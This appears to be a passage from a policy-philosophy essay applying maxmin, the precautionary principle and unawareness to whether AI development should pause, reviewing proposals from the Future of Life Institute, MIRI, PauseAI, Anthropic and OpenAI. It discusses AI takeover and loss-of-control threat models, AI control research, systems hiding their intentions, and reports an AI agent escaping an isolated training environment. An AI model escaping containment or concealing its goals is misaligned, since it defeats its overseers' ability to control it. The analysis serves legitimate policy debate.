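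Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle conflicts with ordinary standards of rational choice. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends the argument to cases where people cannot compare every probability or every outcome, and mentions slowing AI research as an example.

The principle in the first result forbids choosing an option that is more likely to cause a catastrophe than another, but rules out neither option if the two are equally likely to cause one. Suppose two plans for AI each carry a 2% chance of extinction. One has a 68% chance of prosperity and a 30% chance of stagnation, and the other has these two chances reversed. The principle permits either plan, but anyone who prefers prosperity should choose the first. Stewart acknowledges that a supporter of precaution can avoid this contradiction by using other considerations to break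 ties.

The second result is harder to avoid. Here the principle applies only when the risk is not negligible and one option is sufficiently more likely to cause the catastrophe.

| Policy | Extinction | Cure for aging | Ordinary future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 3% | 90% | 7% |
| Pause | 1% | 10% | 89% |

If a difference of two percentage points is enough, the principle forbids proceeding, however valuable the cure is. Stewart proves that no one can consistently accept the principle and allow even one such trade-off. The proof is short, because the principle forbids them all, but it shows how demanding the principle is. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, also finds it hard to reconcile precaution with any trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

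The cutoff for a "negligible" risk therefore matters a great deal. If it is 1%, a 0.9% risk of extinction would not trigger the principle, while a 1.1% risk could outweigh any benefit if the alternative were sufficiently safer. Small disagreements about probability could then decide whether governments pause AI.

Stewart discusses a gentler approach in which an official first keeps every policy that has the highest expected payoff under at least one credible forecast, then uses a more cautious rule to choose among them. In the earlier vacuum decay example, the first step would rule out spending everything on a party unless some credible forecast gave decay more than about a 98.6% chance. But if credible forecasters disagreed about whether pausing or proceeding was better, both would remain after the first step. If the second step were plain maxmin, the official would still need to know which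 catastrophes to count.

### Risks that build up one decision at a time

Whether a catastrophe is likely enough to count also depends on how many decisions the analyst considers together. Vredenburgh, drawing on work by Johanna Thoma, argues that releasing one slightly better AI system may add too little risk to trigger the precautionary principle, although many releases together add a lot. If each release has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, none reaches a 1% cutoff. The chance that at least one of 100 releases causes a catastrophe is about 9.5%.

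The principle might even require officials to go ahead with a single release, since the benefits are significant and the added risk is tiny, but it would probably recommend caution for the whole series. Officials cannot look for a policy that does well at both scales, because the two recommendations conflict.

A pause can also grow through a series of small extensions. At a background risk of 0.09% a year, extending a pause by a month adds a risk of less than 0.01%, which an official could reasonably ignore. If the pause were extended every month for 50 years, the risk would add up to the 4.4% calculated earlier.

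Vredenburgh also discusses dangers with no single dramatic cause, using the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between *decisive* and *accumulative* risks. A decisive risk is an abrupt event, such as a nuclear war. An accumulative risk comes from many changes that gradually weaken the systems people depend on, until some shock causes a collapse. Before a financial crisis, for example, banks can reduce their cash reserves for years without visible harm, because a bank that runs short can borrow from others. Widespread use of AI could weaken political, economic and military systems in a similar way.

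A filter that requires one clear chain of events, or that assesses each AI system separately, might miss such a collapse. Vredenburgh suggests monitoring whole systems, much as central banks use stress tests to check whether banks could survive a sudden shock.

Officials could also set a limit on the total risk from all releases over a decade. If the limit were 1% and each release carried a 0.1% risk, they could allow ten releases but not an eleventh. The same limit could apply to the total background risk from extending a pause. Someone would still have to choose the period, and Vredenburgh doubts that politicians would choose one long enough to justify a ban on powerful AI, given how they have responded to climate change.

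## The dispute over pausing AI when some outcomes cannot be listed

Officials can judge how plausible a catastrophe is only after somebody has thought of it. Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that possibilities nobody has thought of could reverse the case for almost any attempt to improve the long-run future, including attempts to make AI safer. A competition for replies in August 2026 offered up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or an original solution (PhilEvents, *CFP*), but the judges, who included DiGiovanni, did not award that prize. One reply proposed comparing the worst cases of pausing and continuing AI development.

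### Uncertainty without a complete list

DiGiovanni uses "unawareness" to mean that some outcomes have not occurred to people at all, and that people picture the others too vaguely to say how good or bad they are. "Misaligned AI takes over" is vague in this way. It covers both a future in which AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips and one in which AI leaves humanity 1% of the reachable universe.

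Being unaware of an outcome is a different problem from not knowing its probability. People who bet on Ellsberg's second urn don't know the odds, but they know that the ball will be black or red and what each color pays. Someone who is unaware of some outcomes can't list everything that might happen. An analyst who had never thought of AI escaping human control could draw up the non-AI frame in good faith and find that proceeding was better in every state it listed. Considering more probabilities for those states would not reveal the mistake.

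DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026) reduces the argument to three premises. It concerns impartial altruists, who give weight to everyone their actions affect, however distant.

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, people need some reason to expect that an idealized version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If they understand the consequences too coarsely, they have no such reason.
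3. They understand the consequences of every available action that coarsely.

The argument does not apply to ordinary decisions, which people understand much better and have a good record with. An official who only wants today's population to survive the next 20 years therefore faces a milder version of the problem, though superintelligence could make even those years hard to foresee. The argument also does not undermine other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion.

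### When neither policy is better

DiGiovanni's decision rule starts with the hypotheses people are aware of and adds a *catch-all*, which covers every possible world they have left out. The analyst divides each hypothesis into more specific versions, assigns each version a value, and considers many ways of spreading probability among the versions. If the paperclip future is worth 0 and the 1% future is worth 10, an AI takeover has an expected value of 2 when the paperclip future is given an 80% chance and 8 when it is given a 20% chance.

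Under DiGiovanni's rule, one strategy is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. If each does better under some distribution, they are *incomparable*. The rule therefore does not rank pausing and proceeding in the earlier example, because the forecaster worried about AI would pause and the one worried about other dangers would proceed. Maxmin expected utility recommends proceeding, whose lowest expected value is 0.800, compared with 0.792 for pausing.

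Incomparable policies are not tied. If better planning raised survival under a pause by 0.01 in both forecasts, that would break a tie, but the two forecasters would still prefer different policies. Maxmin expected utility would switch to the pause, because its lowest expected utility would be 0.802, compared with 0.800 for the alternative.

DiGiovanni uses the example of AI control, research on keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they have dangerous goals. The model has four possible futures: takeover by rogue AI, rule by benevolent humans, rule by malevolent humans, and the catch-all. Each row of the table changes one part of the model.

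| Assumption that changes | Effect of AI control before | Effect after |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a future under benevolent humans falls from 2 to 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| AI control raises the chance of a takeover by half a point instead of lowering it | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| Most of the probability taken from a takeover goes to the catch-all instead of to benevolent humans | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

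DiGiovanni made up the numbers and says this was deliberate, because no evidence justifies narrower ranges. The first row covers whether the intended result is good, and the other two cover whether the work would achieve it without making something else worse.

A pause could fail in the same three ways. The people it leaves in charge might build a worse future than expected. Careful developers might stop while reckless ones continue, which would raise the risk of a takeover. Or the pause might prevent a takeover but leave people exposed to a war. If the range of reasonable assumptions includes both success and one of these failures, DiGiovanni's rule ranks neither pausing nor proceeding above the other.

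### Whether the unknowns cancel out

The philosopher William MacAskill has defended the usual answer to remote, unpredictable effects, which is that the chance of unexpected harm cancels out the chance of unexpected good, so people can compare just the effects they can estimate. DiGiovanni replies that each new discovery should also change what people expect from the possibilities they haven't discovered yet. Someone who learns of an unexpected way for a pause to backfire has some reason to suspect there are others, but it is unclear how strong that reason is.

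The order in which ideas occur to people is also a poor guide. A bias toward action may lead them to think first of reasons a plan would work, while excessive caution may lead them to think first of ways it could fail. DiGiovanni doesn't know which bias is stronger and doesn't think this ignorance justifies treating them as equal.

In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session with DiGiovanni in July 2026, someone posted a challenge on behalf of the AI system Claude. An urn holds coins with a black side and a grey side, and for every coin biased toward grey it holds another equally biased toward black. A sharp 50% chance of grey seems right for a coin drawn from this urn, even though its bias could be anything. The poster asked why unlisted outcomes should be different. DiGiovanni answered that people can have general reasons to think a set of possibilities is lopsided without being able to name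 any of its members. The answer is sound, but it doesn't show how lopsided the set might be, and a small imbalance would not overturn a strong case for either policy.

Past surprises give some evidence about this, but people interpret them differently. DiGiovanni's clearest example is advice to eat less beef. Many people who cared about animals favored it until they realized that replacing the meat from one cow takes many chickens, which may suffer more in total. A participant in *AMA* replied that people had been discussing this problem since at least 2007, and that debates about how to do the most good had mostly become more precise since 2016 and had taken few unexpected turns. DiGiovanni still counts such cases as unawareness, because people knew of the danger only vaguely. That definition is reasonable, but it makes the record of surprises less informative, since somebody has vaguely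 anticipated almost every one.

### Comparing worst cases instead

*From Cluelessness to Clarity*, a 2026 reply, objects that DiGiovanni's rule is too strict. But it describes the rule as requiring an option to do best in every scenario, which is stricter than the rule DiGiovanni proposed. In the AI-only frame, neither policy does best in both states, yet DiGiovanni's rule would still recommend the pause if every distribution put the chance of uncontrollable AI above 40%.

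The essay's alternative is essentially maxmin, and it too ignores how many bad cases each option has. Under this rule, a patient should take a medicine that may lead to a long and painful hospital stay if refusing it may lead to death. The essay concedes that nobody can find the true worst case, and its rule uses the worst one people have imagined.

The essay then tests the rule on a pause in AI development. If development continues, the worst case is that someone builds and deploys a misaligned system before anyone notices the problem. If responsible developers pause, reckless ones may build and use misaligned systems anyway. The responsible developers' unreleased work also piles up, and releasing it all at once leaves less time to handle it safely. Both worst cases end with misaligned systems in use, so the essay calls the result a tie.

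Maxmin can produce this tie even if AI is the only danger, without a war or pandemic, once the list includes people disobeying the pause. In the AI-only frame, a pause guaranteed 60 because everyone was assumed to obey it. Maxmin would again recommend a pause if we assumed that governments could enforce it everywhere and control what happens when it ends.

The essay then discusses how much people could improve each worst case. It defines the "floor" as the point where improvement stops, which differs from a policy's worst payoff. Developers who continue could add testing, monitoring and staged releases. Governments that pause could use the time to build safety tools and negotiate agreements. The essay does not choose between the policies because it leaves people in the industry to judge how much these measures would help.

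Whether this could break the tie depends on what "improve" means. Suppose safeguards raise the worst payoff from 0 to 20 for proceeding and from 15 to 25 for pausing. Proceeding improves more, but pausing still has the better worst case. If the final payoff counts, the method is ordinary maxmin applied to better-designed policies. If the amount of improvement or effort counts, it is a second criterion, and a strange one, because it can favor a policy for having started out worse.

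Most of these safeguards also make a disaster less likely without making it less severe. Testing may catch nine dangerous systems out of ten, but the tenth can still kill everyone, so catching the other nine does not improve the worst case, which is all that counts under maxmin. The essay recommends finding worst cases by identifying the assumptions behind each one and asking what would happen if they failed. With AI, enough of these questions will uncover scenarios that end in extinction under either policy, so a more thorough search makes a tie more likely.

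*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* suggests another alternative to DiGiovanni's rule, a graded approach in which one option can be better supported than another without being better under every distribution. DiGiovanni worries that the degree of support in such approaches may itself be too vague to guide anyone.

### A state for everything else

An analyst can also represent unforeseen outcomes as a single state. Suppose the worst possible payoff is −50, for lasting misery, and an unforeseen outcome that does no great harm scores 50. The next table adds the state for unforeseen outcomes to the AI-only and non-AI frames.

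| Score of the unlisted state | Added to the AI-only frame | Added to the non-AI frame |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | Pause, by 60 to 0 | Proceed, by 100 to 0 |
| −50 under both policies | Tie at −50 | Tie at −50 |
| −50 if people proceed, 50 if they pause | Pause, by 50 to −50 | Pause, by 0 to −50 |
| 50 if people proceed, −50 if they pause | Proceed, by 0 to −50 | Proceed, by 50 to −50 |

If an analyst gives the unlisted state the worst possible score, −50, the other states no longer affect which policy maxmin recommends. If the state scores −50 under both policies, as with vacuum decay, the policies always tie. If it scores −50 only for the new technology, maxmin always recommends a pause, so the analyst has assumed the answer by choosing that score.

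The unlisted state does less damage if it has a limited probability. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of uncontrollable AI at 50%, which gives expected payoffs of 60 for pausing and 50 for proceeding. The analyst then sets aside a probability c for everything unlisted, which could be worth anything from −50 to 100 under either policy. At the extreme, it favors proceeding by 150 points. Pausing is better under every assumption if:

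10(1 − c) > 150c, or c < 6.25%

With a larger c, the policies are incomparable under DiGiovanni's rule. Maxmin expected utility still recommends the pause, because it assigns the unlisted state the same lowest value, −50, under both policies. If c is 10%, the lowest expected payoffs are 49 for pausing and 40 for proceeding. The reply could therefore have avoided a tie by comparing worst expected payoffs instead of worst outcomes.

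This works only if surprises are equally likely under both policies. If c were 5% for proceeding and 20% for pausing, proceeding would score higher, 45 to 38. The evidence for either number is weak, because it would require estimating the chance of outcomes nobody has imagined.

Quiggin (2004), in *The precautionary principle and the theory of choice under uncertainty*, doubts that a residual "unspecified" event is useful. He describes an alternative model, developed with Simon Grant, in which people consider a limited set of propositions and regard each as true, false or possible. They can add other propositions later, and a proposition is accessible if it would be highly informative about those they already consider. The model describes how awareness grows, but Quiggin admits that it is less clear what people should do before it has grown, and he again falls back on rules of thumb.

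Theories of growing awareness also need a way to revise probabilities. One proposal, called reverse Bayesianism, keeps the relative odds of the old possibilities the same when a new one is discovered. If controllable and uncontrollable AI had probabilities of 70% and 30%, and a newly discovered third possibility gets 10%, the first two fall to 63% and 27%. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get.

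Under maxmin, adding a state can lower a policy's worst payoff but never raise it, so each addition can change the recommendation. In the earlier examples, adding pandemics to the AI-only frame changed the recommendation from a pause to a tie, and adding lasting misery under AI changed it back to a pause. Expecting such changes is a reason to choose policies that people can undo, a consideration Quiggin calls option value. This favors a pause, because people can end it but may be unable to shut down a superintelligence. The advantage shrinks if the pause is likely to become permanent.

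### Whether models are too optimistic

Quiggin thinks the things models leave out tend to be bad. His *incompleteness hypothesis* is that formal models of decisions generally overestimate benefits, and do so by more when people understand the problem less well.

One of his examples is the Rasmussen report of 1974 on nuclear safety, which tried to work out every chain of failures that could cause an accident. It put the chance of a core meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The report had considered that general kind of accident, but not the chain of problems that occurred, which included operator mistakes. The economist William Nordhaus then used the industry's overall record to estimate the rate of accidents that kill at least one person at about 2,000 per million reactor-years, roughly 60 times the 32 in the original study.

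The fact that models are too optimistic is not by itself a reason for caution. Suppose a model scores proceeding at 70 and pausing at 60. If both scores are 15 points too high, proceeding still wins by 55 to 45. Pausing wins only if the model overrates proceeding by over 10 points more than it overrates pausing. Quiggin therefore adds a second assumption, that people understand the consequences of an innovation less well than those of the status quo. Together the two assumptions put a burden of proof on the innovator, similar to the safety margin engineers add after calculating the best design.

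Quiggin favours precaution but rejects maxmin, for much the same reason as Arrow did. He does not offer precaution as a formula, because any formula would belong to another incomplete model. He and DiGiovanni agree that the list of outcomes is always incomplete. But Quiggin expects the missing outcomes to be mostly bad, especially for new technologies, while DiGiovanni thinks nobody knows whether they are mostly good or bad. The nuclear example supports Quiggin on accidents. It is weaker evidence about a technology that might also cure diseases, because a study of accidents could not have overlooked benefits of that kind.

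### Which policy is the innovation

Quiggin's second assumption works best when the status quo has lasted a long time, and he notes that people can disagree about what counts as the innovation. Limits on emissions are new to companies that burn fossil fuels, but doubling the carbon dioxide in the air is also a new change to the climate. AI developers can likewise call a worldwide pause an untested intervention, while their critics say the same of superintelligence.

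Proceeding arguably holds more unforeseen danger than stopping, because nobody has lived alongside a more intelligent kind of agent. Stopping involves fewer radical changes, so people can predict more of what would follow. A participant in *AMA* gave the example of gunpowder, which alchemists discovered while searching for eternal life. They could hardly have imagined modern war. Superintelligence might produce many such inventions within a few years, leaving little time to respond to each.

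On the other side, the world would keep changing during a pause. People would find new uses for existing AI systems, including new weapons, and some future problems may need science that only better AI could provide. Enforcing a worldwide pause might also require surveillance powers that no government has held before, with consequences that are hard to predict. If chips kept improving in the meantime, development could restart with a sudden jump. Supporters of a pause reply that a proper one would also stop progress in chips and algorithms. That would be a larger intervention, with more room for surprises.

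This comparison depends heavily on the length of the pause. After one year, most institutions, weapons and AI systems would still be familiar, so Quiggin's assumption is reasonable and proceeding to superintelligence is the bigger step into the unknown. After 50 years, the paused world could be as hard to imagine now as today's world was in the 1970s, so supporters of a pause that long cannot treat it as the familiar option.

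## The worst cases named in public proposals on AI pace

Most people who campaign for or against a pause never mention maxmin, and many argue from probabilities. But every policy proposal names some dangers and leaves out others, so we can treat it as a list of outcomes and work out what maxmin would recommend from that list. This tests the choice of outcomes rather than the reasoning behind the proposal.

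### Six lists

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI labs for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. AI companies did not pause. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would go much further and ban superintelligence worldwide.

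The campaign group PauseAI also wants an international pause, and in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* it lists the ways its own policy could fail. Some critics accept that a short pause might be useful but oppose one with no end date.

The other two proposals come from companies that build frontier AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for slowing development without stopping it. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities.

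| Proposal | Catastrophes | World without the new AI | Period | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Loss of control of civilization, replacement by AI, propaganda, lost jobs | Other AI work continues | At least six months | No ranking |
| Draft treaty | Death of everyone, harm from enforcing the ban | Safer AI continues under supervision | While "present conditions" last | Death of everyone, by implication |
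| PauseAI | AI catastrophe, other existential risks that AI could have prevented | Smaller and narrower AI continues, but other risks remain | Until there is broad agreement on how to build frontier AI safely | No ranking |
| Case against an indefinite pause | Police state, war, eventual collapse, AI catastrophe | Cures arrive late or never | Decades or centuries | AI catastrophe is worse than a police state |
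| Amodei | Loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism, economic disruption, authoritarian states building AI first | People miss cures, and authoritarian states may take the lead | The current stage of development | No ranking |
| OpenAI | People lose control of their future | Slower progress in science and cyber defense, by implication | No dates | Losing control is worse than never building superintelligence |

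### What maxmin makes of them

Every disaster on the open letter's list comes from continuing, so maxmin recommends the pause. But if the list also includes labs losing control of a stronger system after they resume work six months later, pausing has the same worst case as continuing. The letter asked labs to use the pause to agree on safety rules, which might make a loss of control less likely. Maxmin ignores probabilities, however, so it favors a pause with a fixed end only if the pause makes a later loss of control impossible.

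The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out "the destruction of humanity". By this definition, any superintelligence could kill everyone, so the worst case for allowing one is extinction, whatever its probability. The worst case for the treaty is that it might cause a war, because Article XII would let states stop a forbidden AI project with sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware. A note in the draft calls a single superintelligence built by a country outside the treaty "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange". If enforcement led to such an exchange, and the two disasters were equally bad, maxmin would rank adopting the treaty and allowing superintelligence equally. But a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so if superintelligence would kill everyone, maxmin recommends the treaty.

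The treaty loses this advantage if someone could build superintelligence despite it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a version led by the United States and China instead of a new central agency. They warn that world leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If the scenarios include a successful secret project, extinction is possible with or without the agreement, and maxmin is indifferent.

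Scher and colleagues avoid this tie because they argue from probability. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, since industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They also rank the outcomes. AI might cause economic upheaval, wars, biological attacks or extreme oppression, but "humanity can probably survive them", whereas a permanent AI takeover would plausibly lead to extinction. All these disasters start with more capable AI, so a halt would reduce them too. Their overview leaves out pandemics unrelated to AI. If it included a fatal one that AI would have stopped, the result would be the same tie as in the all-risks frame.

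PauseAI does include that danger, warning that if a pause lasts too long, people might face "other existential risks that we could have avoided with the help of AI". Its list therefore resembles the all-risks frame, and plain maxmin does not favor the pause the group campaigns for. In response to the danger, PauseAI proposes to state clearly when development should resume and to restrict only the largest general models. These measures would reduce the danger from a long pause, but the worst outcome would still be possible.

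PauseAI also cites advice from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that people who face an uncertain deadline should do whatever would be best if the deadline were as early as possible. This worst-case reasoning about dates favors pausing now if the deadline is the arrival of dangerous AI, but it favors building better AI quickly if the deadline is the arrival of an engineered virus that only such AI could stop.

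For Amodei, the main danger of pausing also comes from AI, because authoritarian states might build it first. If people would survive authoritarian states getting AI first but not a loss of control, maxmin recommends the pause that Amodei calls "infeasible and undesirable". If an authoritarian state could lose control of its AI too, pausing and proceeding have equally bad worst cases, so maxmin favors neither. Amodei instead argues from probability. Careful developers can never eliminate the risks, but he thinks they can make them very small. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

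OpenAI ranks outcomes more openly than the others. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Under that ranking, maxmin recommends never building superintelligence if building it could lead to that loss of control and not building it is safe.

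Good alignment (making an AI pursue the goals people intend) would not be enough to change this. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman's warning that even perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. But they also think it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and would allow each step once developers had shown that their safeguards were adequate. Adequate safeguards can still fail, so Altman and Brockman are not using maxmin. Maxmin would rank the options equally if people could lose control of their future without superintelligence, for example to a permanent dictatorship that used weaker AI.

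Some utilitarians who favor faster AI disagree with all of these lists about which outcome is worst. They see value in AI systems that replaced humanity, so maxmin recommends proceeding if replacement is the worst that AI could bring and a delay could end with no complex life at all. That recommendation no longer holds if the AI systems might not be conscious, since a universe full of them could then have no more value than one without life. People alive today would die in either disaster, so this ranking will not appeal to anyone who cares mainly about them.

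### A pause that never ends

A temporary ban can become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. But the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, ended quickly.

Critics of an indefinite pause expect AI to follow the German example, because nobody can prove the safety of a system that might be hiding its intentions. PauseAI would resume development when "provably safe AI" becomes possible, which might take centuries. Scher and colleagues propose more achievable conditions, including a research field that has solved alignment problems for years, wide agreement that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse. They still expect the halt to last decades if necessary.

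A long ban would also get harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a ban on using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. But better algorithms have been cutting the operations needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could train it without monitoring.

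Chips would improve too. PauseAI's page includes an estimate that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 2.5 years, growing 16-fold in a decade. If both trends continued for ten years, the cost of training a model of fixed ability would fall by a factor of about 945,000, so a model that costs $1 million to train today would cost about $1.

Critics conclude that a lasting ban would require a world government and probably a global police state, perhaps after wars against countries that refused to join. Governments have not managed to eliminate tax havens, and a country that broke an AI ban might gain far more than a tax haven does. The distrust created by a global police state could also outlast the pause.

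Supporters of a long pause reply that governments could restrict research and chip improvements as well, and that this would be much easier than watching everyone with a computer. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research they would restrict. Inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. This would reduce the need for a police state, but governments would have to stop the research for decades, including any new approach that needed little computing power.

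Another reply is that countries would abandon the pause before they accepted a police state. That seems likely, at least in democracies, but AI development would then resume whether or not it was safe.

Maxmin does not support the critics even when a police state is on the list. Some of them accept that an AI catastrophe would be worse, and if these are the only two extreme outcomes, maxmin recommends the pause. The critics also mention that a society that stagnated for centuries might eventually collapse and leave no survivors. They don't consider this very plausible, but including it produces a tie. Their case depends instead on the judgment that the evidence for an AI catastrophe is too weak to justify policing the whole world.

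Maxmin would recommend proceeding if a permanent police state were worse than extinction and only a pause could lead to one. It is hard to defend the assumption that only a pause could. Scher and colleagues warn that a company that built a controllable superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivaled power, with little to stop them from making it permanent. They think the agreement they propose carries some risk of authoritarian abuse, but less than the current path does.

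### Pauses with conditions

Some proposals try to improve the worst case of pausing by making the pause depend on evidence. Under a conditional pause, developers continue until a system becomes dangerously capable, then stop until they can show that it is safe. For example, a regulator might require a pause once an AI agent can complete 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and keep running without human help.

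A conditional pause lets researchers study more powerful systems than a pause today would. It may also attract more support, because nobody has to give up what they are already doing. If AI turned out to be controllable, people would get its benefits without delay.

The payoffs from the earlier all-risks table show what an ideal version would achieve, one in which evaluations always revealed whether AI was controllable, in time to stop it if necessary.

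| Policy | Controllable, no threat | Controllable, threat | Uncontrollable, no threat | Uncontrollable, threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Conditional pause | 100 | 100 | 60 | 0 |

The conditional pause does at least as well as the other two policies in every state. Plain maxmin still ranks all three equally, because everyone dies in the last state whatever people do. If an analyst ignores that state, the conditional pause has a worst payoff of 60, compared with 0 for the others.

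One missed system brings the worst payoff back to 0, as with the safety tests discussed earlier. A false alarm does the same if a pandemic arrives during the unnecessary pause. So in practice, the case for a conditional pause depends on how often the evaluations fail.

Scher and colleagues expect them to fail too often, since nobody can reliably predict when AI will develop dangerous abilities. They also argue that governments must act before anyone trains a system with such abilities, because afterward governments would have to control how people used it as well as how they trained new ones. PauseAI likewise notes that a model's abilities are hard to predict before training, though it would allow some training runs that regulators judged safe.

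OpenAI's plan is a kind of conditional pause, with repeated limits instead of a single one. According to Constantin, the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what AI models were doing, but Altman and Brockman do not specify where it should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. OpenAI says it has already paused training and testing of its most capable models once, in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from an isolated training environment.

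Amodei would also let the government block dangerous systems, and he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to help build its successors. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this waiting period and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

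These measures would buy only a little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

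The estimates assume the waiting periods apply throughout the period of rapid progress, and they are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland estimates the six-week training delay pushes back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. He thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. This fallback makes a permanent halt by the United States alone less likely, but it would also restart the race that the pause was supposed to prevent.
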